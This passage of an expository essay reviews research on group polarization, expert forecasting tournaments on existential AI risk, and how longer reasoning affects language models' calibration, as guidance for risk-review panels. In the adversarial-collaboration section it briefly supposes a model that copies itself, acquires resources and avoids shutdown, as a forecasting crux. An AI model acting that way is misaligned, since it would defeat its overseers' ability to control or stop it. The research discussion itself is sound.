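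| Dilemmas on which people lean toward caution | 1 (risky) to 7 | 5.27 | 5.45 | 3% |

Every average moved away from the middle, although the last shift was too small to be statistically significant. By 1995 researchers had done more than 200 studies of the effect, and they have since looked for it in groups of language models.

Eight of the ten studies used unanimous agreement as their stopping rule. In *The Roles of Information, Discussion, and Consensus in Group Risk Taking*, Wallach and Kogan tested whether that rule caused the shift. They put 360 students into groups of five. Some groups talked until they agreed, some talked without having to agree, and some had to agree without talking. The groups that talked moved substantially toward risk, whether or not they had to agree. The groups that agreed without talking ended near the average of their members' first answers, much as DeGroot's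 averaging model would predict. A panel therefore cannot avoid polarization just by dropping the requirement to agree.

### What should happen as discussion lengthens

Psychologists have two main explanations of polarization, which predict different effects of discussion length. According to the persuasive-arguments account, each member knows a few of the possible arguments on an issue and mostly voices those for the side they favour. Members of a group that leans one way therefore hear new reasons for what they already thought. In one experiment that Lamm and colleagues review, 76% of the arguments supported the side participants initially preferred. In other experiments, people shifted after reading new arguments without learning who held which position.

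According to the social-comparison account, people like to hold the admired position a little more strongly than average. When they discover that others agree with them more than they had thought, they take a more extreme position to stay above the average. This account also has direct support, because people shift when they see others' positions without hearing any arguments.

If only new arguments cause the shift, it should slow as they run out. Suppose a group has four members, and in each round each member has a 20% chance of mentioning any given argument they know. An argument that all four know has a 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% chance of coming up in the first round, while one that a single member knows has a 20% chance. After three rounds, the chances are 93% and 49%. After ten, they are above 99% and 89%. Arguments that everyone knows therefore tend to come up early, and a longer discussion mainly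 adds those that only one member knows.

Arguments raised late in a discussion may not support the early ones. In a **hidden profile**, the facts that everyone knows favour one conclusion, while the facts scattered among individual members favour a different and better one. Suppose all four reviewers have read a report of tests that an AI system passed, and each also knows of a different failure. On the assumptions above, about two of the four failures would still be unmentioned after three rounds. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the idea in 1985 and found that groups tended to settle on the conclusion that the shared facts supported. When James Larson and colleagues recorded medical teams discussing cases in 1996, shared facts came up earlier than unshared ones. When there is a hidden profile, a longer discussion could reverse an early shift if members keep searching for new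 facts and the group doesn't stop as soon as it agrees.

Social comparison could work faster, since everyone can state a position in one round. It could also last longer, because if every member tries to stay slightly ahead of the average, the average keeps moving without new arguments. The account includes no point at which this would stop.

Evenly split groups can distinguish between the two explanations. If social comparison dominates, each half should become more extreme and the gap between them should grow. The gap should shrink if arguments dominate, because each half hears unfamiliar reasons from the other. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments of this kind with 455 students. The halves moved much closer together, and this shift was large compared with the ordinary polarization found in the same experiments.

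That result favours persuasive arguments, and *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* goes further, claiming that arguments alone explain polarization. It responded to Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, who held that comparison supplies the motive for a shift and arguments make it easier. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis concluded that both processes contribute and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization*, which summarises 11 experiments run mostly in West Germany, also somewhat favours arguments. It is therefore important to know a review panel's composition before deciding how long it should deliberate, because the same extra hour could make a like-minded panel's estimate more extreme but bring a divided panel closer to agreement.

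### Repeating an argument

Both explanations concern what group members hear from others. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, instead asked how much of the shift comes from members repeating their own views. Their experiments are useful here because people speak on an issue more often in a longer discussion.

In an ordinary discussion, people hear most about the topics they speak about most. To separate speaking from hearing, Brauer and colleagues scripted the first experiment. They formed 35 groups of four students whose members were all on the same side, or neutral, on five political issues, such as health care and military spending. The students met in pairs for 15 one-minute exchanges, and each had 30 seconds to give an opinion on an assigned issue while the other listened. Each student spoke on a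 given issue zero, one, two, four or six times. The schedule made this number almost unrelated to how often the student heard others speak on the issue.

The researchers measured extremity as the distance from the middle of a 29-point scale, so the maximum was 14. After adjustment for the students' starting views, extremity averaged 5.81 on discussed issues and 4.84 on undiscussed ones. Each time a student stated their own view, extremity rose by 0.09 points. Hearing another statement added 0.05 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Hearing from one more person added 0.21 points, just short of statistical significance. A point may therefore have more effect when three colleagues each make it once than when one colleague makes it three times.

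Brauer and colleagues then transcribed recordings from 16 groups, chosen because repetition had affected them especially strongly or especially weakly. Repetition had more effect in groups whose members took up one another's arguments. The correlation was 0.62, or 0.54 after adjusting for the quality of the arguments. Choosing groups from the extremes tends to inflate a correlation, so the researchers tested the idea directly in the second experiment.

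This time, groups of three talked freely about six issues for 16 minutes. The researchers told two members to keep raising particular issues. In half the groups, they secretly told the third member to reuse the others' arguments, with phrases such as "I agree with Andy". In the other half, they told the third member to avoid doing so. Across the 44 groups analysed, average extremity rose from 8.36 to 8.85. Each additional statement of a person's own view added 0.44 points in groups where the third member reused arguments and 0.14 points in the others, where the effect was not distinguishable from zero. Hearing others speak more often had no detectable effect.

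The evidence for echoing is weaker than the difference between 0.44 and 0.14 suggests. That difference was statistically significant only when the researchers left out one group, whose members had almost nothing to say about any issue. Echoing changed how closely a person's shift followed the number of times they had spoken, but groups with an echoing member did not polarize significantly more overall.

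The effect of repetition is also small. In the first experiment, speaking six times instead of never corresponds to about half a point on the 29-point scale. Both analyses fitted straight lines, so they cannot show whether the sixth statement matters as much as the first. Even so, repetition can continue to cause drift after a group runs out of new arguments. Brauer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people became more extreme after thinking about a topic for longer, or after stating their attitude to it more often, without a group present. They think the most likely reason echoing matters is that people take it as a sign that their argument was good. A reviewer who draws that conclusion is counting one argument twice, which is the error that raised an estimate from 10% to 50% in the earlier example.

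### How quickly polarization appears

Groups can polarize within minutes. In Brauer and colleagues' second experiment, groups discussed six issues in 16 minutes, or under three minutes each on average. Keating, Van Boven and Judd (2016), in *Partisan underestimation of the polarizing influence of group discussion*, ran 15-minute discussions among groups of four to six like-minded people. One experiment asked whether Barack Obama or George W. Bush had been the better president, and the other asked about support for Obama or Mitt Romney in the 2012 election. Attitudes polarized in both. A review panel may therefore drift even if its chair limits discussion to 15 minutes.

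The participants also misremembered their earlier attitudes as more extreme than they had been, and their new attitudes helped predict this error even after the researchers controlled for the original ones. People whose attitudes have shifted can therefore sincerely report little change. A panel that wants to measure its signed shift has to record private estimates before anyone speaks, because asking members afterwards would make the shift look too small.

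None of these experiments took ratings partway through a discussion or gave matched groups different amounts of time on the same issue. They show that a short discussion can change ratings, but not whether a second fifteen minutes would add as much change as the first, add none, or reverse some of it. The only clean comparison of lengths is in the study of agreement without discussion, which compared some discussion with none.

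### Mock juries and open-ended scales

Juries that award punitive damages resemble risk panels more closely than students discussing de Gaulle do, because they have to turn a shared impression into a number. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) reports on more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total. Jurors first judged a case alone and then deliberated as a jury. Dollar awards after deliberation were systematically higher than the median juror's earlier figure, which the researchers call a severity shift. On a bounded scale of how severe the punishment should be, deliberation instead raised high ratings and lowered low ones, as in ordinary polarization.

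The same kind of deliberation raised dollar awards but moved ratings towards the extremes. Sunstein and colleagues attribute the rise in dollars to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one. Arithmetic could also contribute. Suppose six jurors favour awards of $0, $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $1 million and $5 million. The median is $250,000, but the mean is $1.1 million. If the jury averaged these figures, its award would be more than four times the median, even if no argument had changed a juror's mind. Dollar awards have no upper limit, so one very high figure can raise the mean a lot, whereas a bounded rating scale limits this effect.

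Risk panels use both kinds of scale. The ransomware panel described at the start estimated probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%, and the damage from an attack, which has no upper limit. Discussion could therefore raise a panel's damage estimate while leaving its probability estimates unchanged or lowering them. Small probabilities behave partly like dollar amounts, though, because estimates of them can also have a long upper tail.

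It's less clear which way a rhetorical asymmetry would push an AI review. Pointing out that a disaster is unlikely may be a weak answer to a vivid account of it. But members who want to approve a release may find it easy to dismiss a harm that nobody has seen. The jury experiment is evidence that a topic can favour one direction whatever the group's initial lean, but it doesn't show which direction other topics favour. Deliberation also made the erratic variation in juries' dollar awards worse, so a second jury hearing the same case might have reached a very different figure.

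### Deliberative polls

The largest body of evidence against routine polarization comes from deliberative polls, in which organisers recruit a random sample of the public to discuss policy in small groups. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, moderators intervene little, and panels of experts answer questions between sessions. Each participant fills in an anonymous questionnaire before and after.

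In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues pooled 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 combinations of group and issue. They scored attitudes from 0 to 1 and counted a group as polarizing on an issue if its mean moved toward the nearer end of the scale. This happened in only 45% of the combinations. On average, the mean moved 0.022 toward the middle, which would take a group from 0.60 to about 0.58. The spread within groups fell in just under 60% of cases, but by very little.

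Participants revised their first opinions by about 0.20 on average, and group means moved by about 0.09, in one direction or the other. These movements are as large as many in the polarization experiments, but the group's initial lean did not predict their direction. This is much closer to the behaviour that probability theory implies for a coherent reviewer.

Deliberative polls last far longer than a 15-minute laboratory discussion, often running over several days, so length alone evidently does not force a group to extremes. They also differ from laboratory groups in almost every other respect, and no one can credit the extra time with the moderation. Luskin and colleagues stress three features of the format:

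- Groups do not have to reach a decision or a consensus.
- Moderators discourage people from announcing which option they prefer, and there are no votes or shows of hands.
- Random sampling and assignment put people with different views in the same group.

The last feature may explain much of the difference between the two sets of results. Polarization experiments usually select people who already agree, and in the experiments with evenly split groups, members who disagreed moved closer together. The second feature limits social comparison, because members cannot easily compare themselves with others who have not declared a position. Both explanations are plausible but untested, because the polls did not vary the features one at a time. James Fishkin, one of the researchers, devised the format.

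Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, coded full transcripts of an online deliberative poll in which 284 people took part in five one-hour discussions. Well-justified arguments that one participant addressed directly to another predicted opinion change most consistently. Gains in knowledge and movement toward extremes explained less. This suggests that arguments caused much of the change, but the arguments were not randomly assigned, so people may have directed their best reasons at those who already seemed open to them. Participants answered questionnaires only before and after the whole event, so the study again provides a single measurement of change, here for five hours of discussion.

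### From attitudes and dilemmas to probabilities

In a choice dilemma, participants give the lowest chance of success they would accept, not an estimate of how likely success is. A participant who lowers the acceptable chance of winning the football game from 50% to 30% has become willing to try the play at worse odds, but doesn't think it is more likely to work. The equivalent number in an AI review is the limit for release, which is the highest risk the panel would accept. A panel could keep its risk estimate at 10% throughout and still change its decision by raising its limit from 8% to 12%. The risky shift is evidence about changes in this limit, and a panel that fixes its limit before the discussion removes one way the discussion could change the outcome.

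Attitude scales have a different weakness. No outcome can show whether "strongly favour" was right, so calibration does not apply to them. Attitudes to a health care system can also polarize because people want to display their values, a motive that may be weaker when they estimate how often a machine part fails.

Some researchers did ask for probabilities. Chicago Booth's article states that polarization extends to matters of fact, such as how likely a product is to reach a sales target. Almost all of the 11 experiments in *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* found polarization, and some of them involved probability estimation. Two teams analysed the same set of likelihood judgements, made on a scale from 0% to 100%, in different ways. Willem Doise found that group positions became more extreme after discussion. Kogan and Wallach, who had collected the data, measured how extreme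 each individual was and found that individuals did not become more extreme and, if anything, became more moderate.

Lamm and colleagues explain how both results can hold. Suppose four reviewers put the chance of an event at 80%, 70%, 60% and 30%, with a mean of 60%. After discussion, the fourth reviewer moves to 50% and nobody else changes. The mean rises to 65%, further from an even chance, so the group has polarized. Yet no reviewer has become more extreme, and their average distance from 50% has fallen from 20 points to 15. Lamm and colleagues think much of the published polarization arose this way. They note one exception, a 1971 experiment by David Myers and George Bishop that used only hypothetical decisions on which participants already leaned clearly one way. In that experiment, individuals also became more extreme. A panel's mean alone doesn't show whether a dissenter moved toward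 the majority or members generally became more extreme, and the two call for different responses.

Goodman's experiment comes closest to a direct comparison, because the same people did three tasks. Twenty-four men worked alone, then in six groups of four, then alone again. On the choice dilemmas, the groups reproduced Stoner's pattern of shifts toward risk and caution. When betting their own money on coin flips, the groups mostly preferred riskier gambles than their members had chosen alone.

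In the third task, each man saw 80 sticks, each part blue and part yellow. He had to say which of two populations each stick had probably come from, and how many times more likely that population was (the likelihood ratio). One population averaged 4.5 inches of blue and the other 2.5. Goodman fitted a line relating each group's likelihood ratios to the average of its members' earlier ones, on a logarithmic scale. The groups showed no common shift. The slope was below 1 in four groups, meaning less extreme judgements, and above 1 in two. At the lowest slope, 0.47, a stick that members had judged 10 to 1 on average would be judged about 3 to 1 by the group. At the highest, 1.32, it would be about 21 to 1. Goodman drew no conclusion about whether groups make more extreme estimates than individuals.

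Conformity was much clearer. In the last session, 22 of the 24 men gave likelihood ratios closer to their group's than to their own original ones, and 17 did the same on the dilemmas. This may partly reflect a tendency to repeat the most recent answer, since three men who worked alone throughout also ended closer to their second set of answers than to their first. But the groups had settled on very different standards, and members kept those standards afterward. With only six groups, the experiment could have missed a modest average shift in either direction. It still suggests that convergence is a safer prediction than polarization when people judge evidence, and that a second panel could converge just as firmly on a different number.

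A group can shift clearly toward an extreme without reasoning badly, because people with independent evidence for the same view should become more extreme when they combine it. Experimenters who select people already on the same side will often select people who have separate reasons for their view. To tell a justified shift from one caused by counting the same evidence twice, researchers would need to know where each person's evidence came from and what the right answer was, and the classic experiments on attitudes recorded neither.

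## Expert panels that estimated risks over weeks or months

The classic discussion experiments lasted minutes and mostly recorded attitudes. Two Forecasting Research Institute projects come much closer to a risk panel. Participants estimated the probability that AI or another threat would cause a catastrophe, argued about their estimates for two to four months with people who disagreed, and then updated them, though most changed them very little.

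### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered human extinction and any collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Eleven participants were sceptics, who had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in short-term forecasting tournaments. The other eleven participants, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

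The project ran through April and May 2023. The organisers paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Most of the debate took place on a moderated online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for "cruxes". A crux was a question, usually one that would be resolved by 2030, whose answer would change someone's estimate of the long-run risk. Participants did not have to reach agreement, and the discussion ended on a fixed date.

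| Estimate | Before | After | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% | −5 | −0.29 |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | −4.6 | −0.24 |

The sceptics' median estimate rose while their mean fell. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six lowered their estimates and none raised them.

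The last column uses the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, so evidence of a given strength moves the log-odds by the same amount wherever an estimate starts. The concerned group's median moved 250 times as far as the sceptics' in percentage points, but only about 1.6 times as far in log-odds. The sceptics' median shifted as if they had seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and the concerned group's as if the ratio were 0.75. Both ratios represent much weaker evidence than the alarming test result in the earlier example, which had a ratio of 3.

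How much the camps seem to have converged also depends on the scale. The gap between their medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, from 24.9 to 19.9, but by only 8% in log-odds. The concerned group's odds of catastrophe were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 208 times at the end. Percentage points are better for calculating expected deaths, but log-odds are better for judging how much the participants learned from each other, which by that measure was little.

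A real oversight panel might have treated all 22 people as one group and reported a single figure. The camps' estimates didn't overlap, so the overall median would have been halfway between those of the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the other camp. That median fell from 3.5% to 2.2%, while the overall mean fell from about 14.5% to 12.1%. With a limit of 3%, a panel that reported its median would have changed its decision because of the two people nearest the middle, even though the camps remained far apart.

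### What else could have moved the forecasts

These shifts are weak evidence about the effect of discussion, because events outside the project could also have changed people's estimates during those eight weeks. OpenAI had just released its language model GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to respond. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave the policy response as their reason. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research seemed more likely than before. Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose, one moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that falls short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

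If estimates were equally likely to rise or fall, six independent changes would all go the same way about 3% of the time. Something probably did lower the concerned group's estimates, but it could have been news, which reaches everyone at once, rather than discussion. Rosenberg and colleagues had no control group of similar people who forecast twice at the same interval without talking. Such a group would have shown the effect of the news and how much estimates vary when people simply answer again. A rise from 0.10% to 0.12% could easily be that kind of variation.

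The sceptics worked more than twice as long as the other camp, and their median moved less in log-odds. This doesn't show how the length of deliberation affects estimates, because participants chose their own hours and the two camps differed in many other ways.

The project contains one suggestive comparison of thinking time. Participants spent about ten minutes each on some questions, as "flash" forecasts, and later spent about an hour on those the organisers found most promising. One of these asked about two separate events by 2030 in which AI systems kill large and increasing numbers of people. In the flash round, this was among the developments that would have alarmed the concerned group most. After the longer exercise, the median concerned participant said that such events would lower their estimate of existential catastrophe to 17%, though individual answers ran from 6% to 90%. The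 organisers had also made the question more precise between the two rounds, so the extra time may not have caused the reversal.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The adversarial collaboration followed a larger project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute organised the tournament and recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, disease and other sources. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Superforecasters and experts met later. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

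The organisers could not pay forecasters according to whether humanity survives to 2100, so they offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

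Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the participants' continued disagreement would be puzzling if they were Bayesian agents methodically weighing evidence. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two such agents have the same prior and their estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants instead looked for confirming evidence, and did so more freely on questions too far in the future for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

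That evidence also fits honest disagreement. Aumann's theorem requires a shared prior, and Rosenberg and colleagues think their two camps started from different ones. People who disagree about the distant future would make similar short-range forecasts and very different long-range ones. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

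Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one said their team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that they had waited more than a week for feedback and forgotten the question by then. Another wanted live calls instead of comment threads. A third commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The adversarial collaboration partly tested these complaints, since it had moderators, regular calls and people chosen for explaining their views well. The camps still hardly moved, so poor engagement can't be the main explanation.

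### Changing the question instead of the discussion

The same participants disagreed far less when the organisers asked about other AI outcomes.

| Question in the adversarial collaboration | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes the death of over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
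| AI has one of several severe effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |

The severe effects in the third row include extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. Panel members largely agree that powerful AI is coming and that it could go very badly, but they disagree about the timing and severity. If they estimated only the first quantity, they would wrongly conclude that they see AI completely differently.

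The response format can matter even more. A commenter on the tournament announcement pointed to a survey of the public in which asking for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. A Forecasting Research Institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible. Even a small fraction of that effect would exceed any change that months of discussion produced in the experts' estimates. A panel that switches from percentages to odds between rounds could therefore wrongly conclude that its members had changed their minds.

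### An hour with a public audience

People new to the subject can change their estimates much faster than expert panels. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then had a 35-minute conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took audience questions for 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asking for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

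Among the 89 people whose two surveys the researchers could match, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 did not change. In log-odds, the mean rose by about 0.26 over one persuasive evening. The concerned group of experts shifted by a similar amount in the opposite direction over eight weeks, though that shift was small compared with the gap between the camps.

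Participants who were less familiar with the subject were much more likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs and 3% lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, which is too few to establish a trend. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the difference between them arose during the event.

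The audience's mean estimate seems to have risen simply because some people found the case for high risk convincing. This doesn't look like group polarization, because the mean started almost exactly at 50%, so discussion had no initial lean to amplify, and people's starting estimates did not significantly predict whether they would shift.

The study had no control group, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and people who had just heard him may have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The audience had chosen to attend, and its initial estimates were far above the 5% median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Respondents picked from seven ranges, which the researchers converted to midpoints, so a move from 59% to 61% would count as 20 points and one from 41% to 59% as no change.

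Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and most among those with little prior familiarity. People whose estimates went up tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as additional evidence that people had updated their beliefs. The same pattern would appear if a speaker's fluency had persuaded them.

Brief exposure to arguments about AI risk can apparently raise or lower people's estimates, depending on the audience and how the case is presented. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls in which about 570 people gave a probability of extinction or disempowerment, read one of eleven short texts, including a control, and answered again. In the first survey, participants were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them.

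### Accuracy on questions with known answers

No one can tell until 2100 whether these shifts made the forecasts more or less accurate. Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions have answers now, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on 38 of them. Experts working within their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

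Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average forecaster and one at the 84th percentile. That gain came from combining forecasts, which doesn't require discussion. Similarly, Choi and colleagues found that most of the benefit of debate between language models came from the vote. But because the comparison is between individuals and medians, it doesn't establish whether the median after months of discussion was more accurate than the median of the first private forecasts would have been.

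Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. Averaging forecasts can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, because it only cancels errors in opposite directions. Grouping superforecasters together probably didn't help, since few members would have argued for faster progress.

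The correlations between accuracy on these questions and long-run estimates were all close to zero, so a panel can't use that accuracy to decide whether its sceptics should move toward its worried members or the reverse.

Evidence that discussion itself improves forecasts comes mainly from shorter procedures. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) uses two sets of estimates. Members study a question and answer privately, see one another's answers and discuss the reasons, then answer privately again. They don't have to reach a consensus, and an analyst averages their second answers. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* used this protocol and found that most people moved toward the correct answer. Some of that movement could be ordinary polarization, because a group that already leans toward the correct answer gets closer to it by leaning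 further. The improvement came from a single revision, so it isn't evidence that more revisions would help.

*Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes how Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a four-year geopolitical forecasting contest run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. They put the top 2% of their volunteers, the original superforecasters, in teams to sharpen one another's thinking. Their entry won easily, but the win can't show how much the teamwork added, because the team members had already been chosen for accuracy.

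### Why the experts moved so little

Contact between opposing sides is not enough to produce agreement. In the laboratory, groups split evenly between two sides moved much closer together after a short discussion, but in the adversarial collaboration, most of the gap between the two sides remained after eight weeks.

One difference is that the students heard unfamiliar arguments. If new arguments cause most of the movement, people who already know them should barely react, and the Harvard audience barely did. The participants in the adversarial collaboration knew the debate well by the end. When asked for the other side's best arguments, each camp gave a list that closely matched the other side's own. They disagreed about how much weight those arguments deserved, and repeating them for another month would not settle that. The concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments,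 while the sceptics distrusted such reasoning and started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked everyone how their estimates would change if METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group found by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Two sceptics, who had put the risk of catastrophe at 0.02% and 0.5%, said they would both raise their estimates to 5%. The second thought there was a 3.5% chance of such a finding. To be consistent, that sceptic would have to expect to lower their estimate to about 0.34% if nobody made the finding, because 3.5% of 5% plus 96.5% of 0.34% comes to 0.5%. The researchers used this relationship to check the answers, and only six of 647 sets were impossible. Discussion can't produce a finding of this kind, which would change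 some sceptics' estimates far more than the whole project did.

Participants didn't always predict well what would change their estimates. Concerned forecasters often expected particular new policies to have very little effect, but three of them lowered their estimates that spring because policymakers and the public were paying more attention.

The same fact can also push people's estimates in opposite directions, so a group's average can stay the same even when its members react strongly. Of the 22 participants, ten said that economic growth above 15% in a single year before 2070 would make them more worried about AI, eight said it would make them less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful systems, and others as proof that humans could control them. Two members of the concerned group said that the METR finding would lower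 their estimates, one from 60% to 3%, because they thought a model that revealed such abilities in a test would probably be aligned with its makers' wishes.

Each camp also expected to learn a lot from hearing that its own peers had changed their minds by 2030, and much less from hearing that the other camp had. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is because people take it as a sign of new evidence when someone whose reasoning they respect changes their mind. If so, a panel's estimate could stay the same for weeks and then move quickly once one respected member changes their mind, and a stability rule might end the discussion just before that happens.

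Scientists who set out to resolve a dispute together, usually by running joint studies, also report limited changes in their beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of them described some change, 24% described none and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify either way. They rarely abandoned their original theory, but often gained a clearer idea of when each side's theory applied. A long discussion could similarly help a risk panel, for example by producing a list of the tests that would change its members' minds, even if its final probability estimate was the same as its first.

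## Experiments on a single model given more time to reason

Few of the human studies varied only how long people deliberated. Researchers can do this easily with a language model by giving it the same question many times and changing only how much it writes before it answers. The model receives no one else's opinion, so these experiments separate the effect of length from the effect of other people's views.

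### How researchers set the length and measure confidence

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers measure its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The thinking budget is the limit on this length. Some developers let users set a maximum number of tokens, while others offer effort levels such as low, medium and high. Researchers can also ask for brief or thorough reasoning in the prompt, though the model may not comply. They can also cut the reasoning off partway and prompt the model for an answer, or add the word "Wait" when the model is about to finish, which makes it continue.

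To measure confidence, researchers usually ask the model for the probability that its answer is correct. They group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average absolute gap, weighted by group size. If a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and 70 are right, the error is 20 percentage points.

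The wording of the prompt can ruin this measurement. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models' predictions of 300 events from the betting exchange Kalshi. GPT-5.2, set to its highest reasoning effort, had the worst calibration error, at 39.5 points. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and the probability of "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a probability above 50% for 299 of the 300 questions. Only 40% of the events happened, so if it had also answered "yes" almost every time, about 40% of its answers would have been right, but 65% were. The probabilities were therefore almost certainly its confidence in whichever answer it gave. If so, its average confidence of 80% was about 15 points too high. The study also compared different models, so it couldn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

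*CALIBER* (2026) treats a model's confidence before reasoning as an estimate of whether it can solve the question, and its confidence afterwards as an estimate of whether a particular answer is right.

### Guessing how sure the experts were

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoning budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. Their first test used 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors label many statements with their confidence: low, medium, high or very high. The researchers hid the labels and asked models to guess them. The second test used 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has classified, in classes that include "carcinogenic", "probably carcinogenic", "possibly carcinogenic"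 and "not classifiable".

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Climate statements | Cancer hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence with no reasoning | 6% | 15.6% |
| Overconfidence with a few hundred tokens | 21.3% (at 384) | 35.6% (at 320) |
| Accuracy with no reasoning | 41.7% | 66.9% |
| Accuracy with the largest budget | 41.7% | 62.2% |

Lacombe and colleagues call the model overconfident when its guesses are higher on average than the experts' labels, regardless of how sure it is of those guesses. They scored the climate labels from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high". If the experts labelled two statements "low" and "high" and the model guessed "medium" and "very high", the experts' average would be 1 and the model's would be 2, so the model would count as overconfident.

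On the cancer set, overconfidence means overstating a hazard, such as calling a substance "probably carcinogenic" when the experts found it only "possibly" so. The model's guesses are therefore close to risk estimates, and a few hundred tokens of reasoning raised them. They are not exactly risk estimates, because IARC's classes describe the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not how likely it is to give a person cancer.

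A higher climate label doesn't mean more danger, since experts can be very confident that a danger is small. The model may have drifted toward certainty in general, which on the cancer set looks the same as drifting toward danger. A researcher could tell the two apart by also asking the model how strong the evidence is that each substance is safe.

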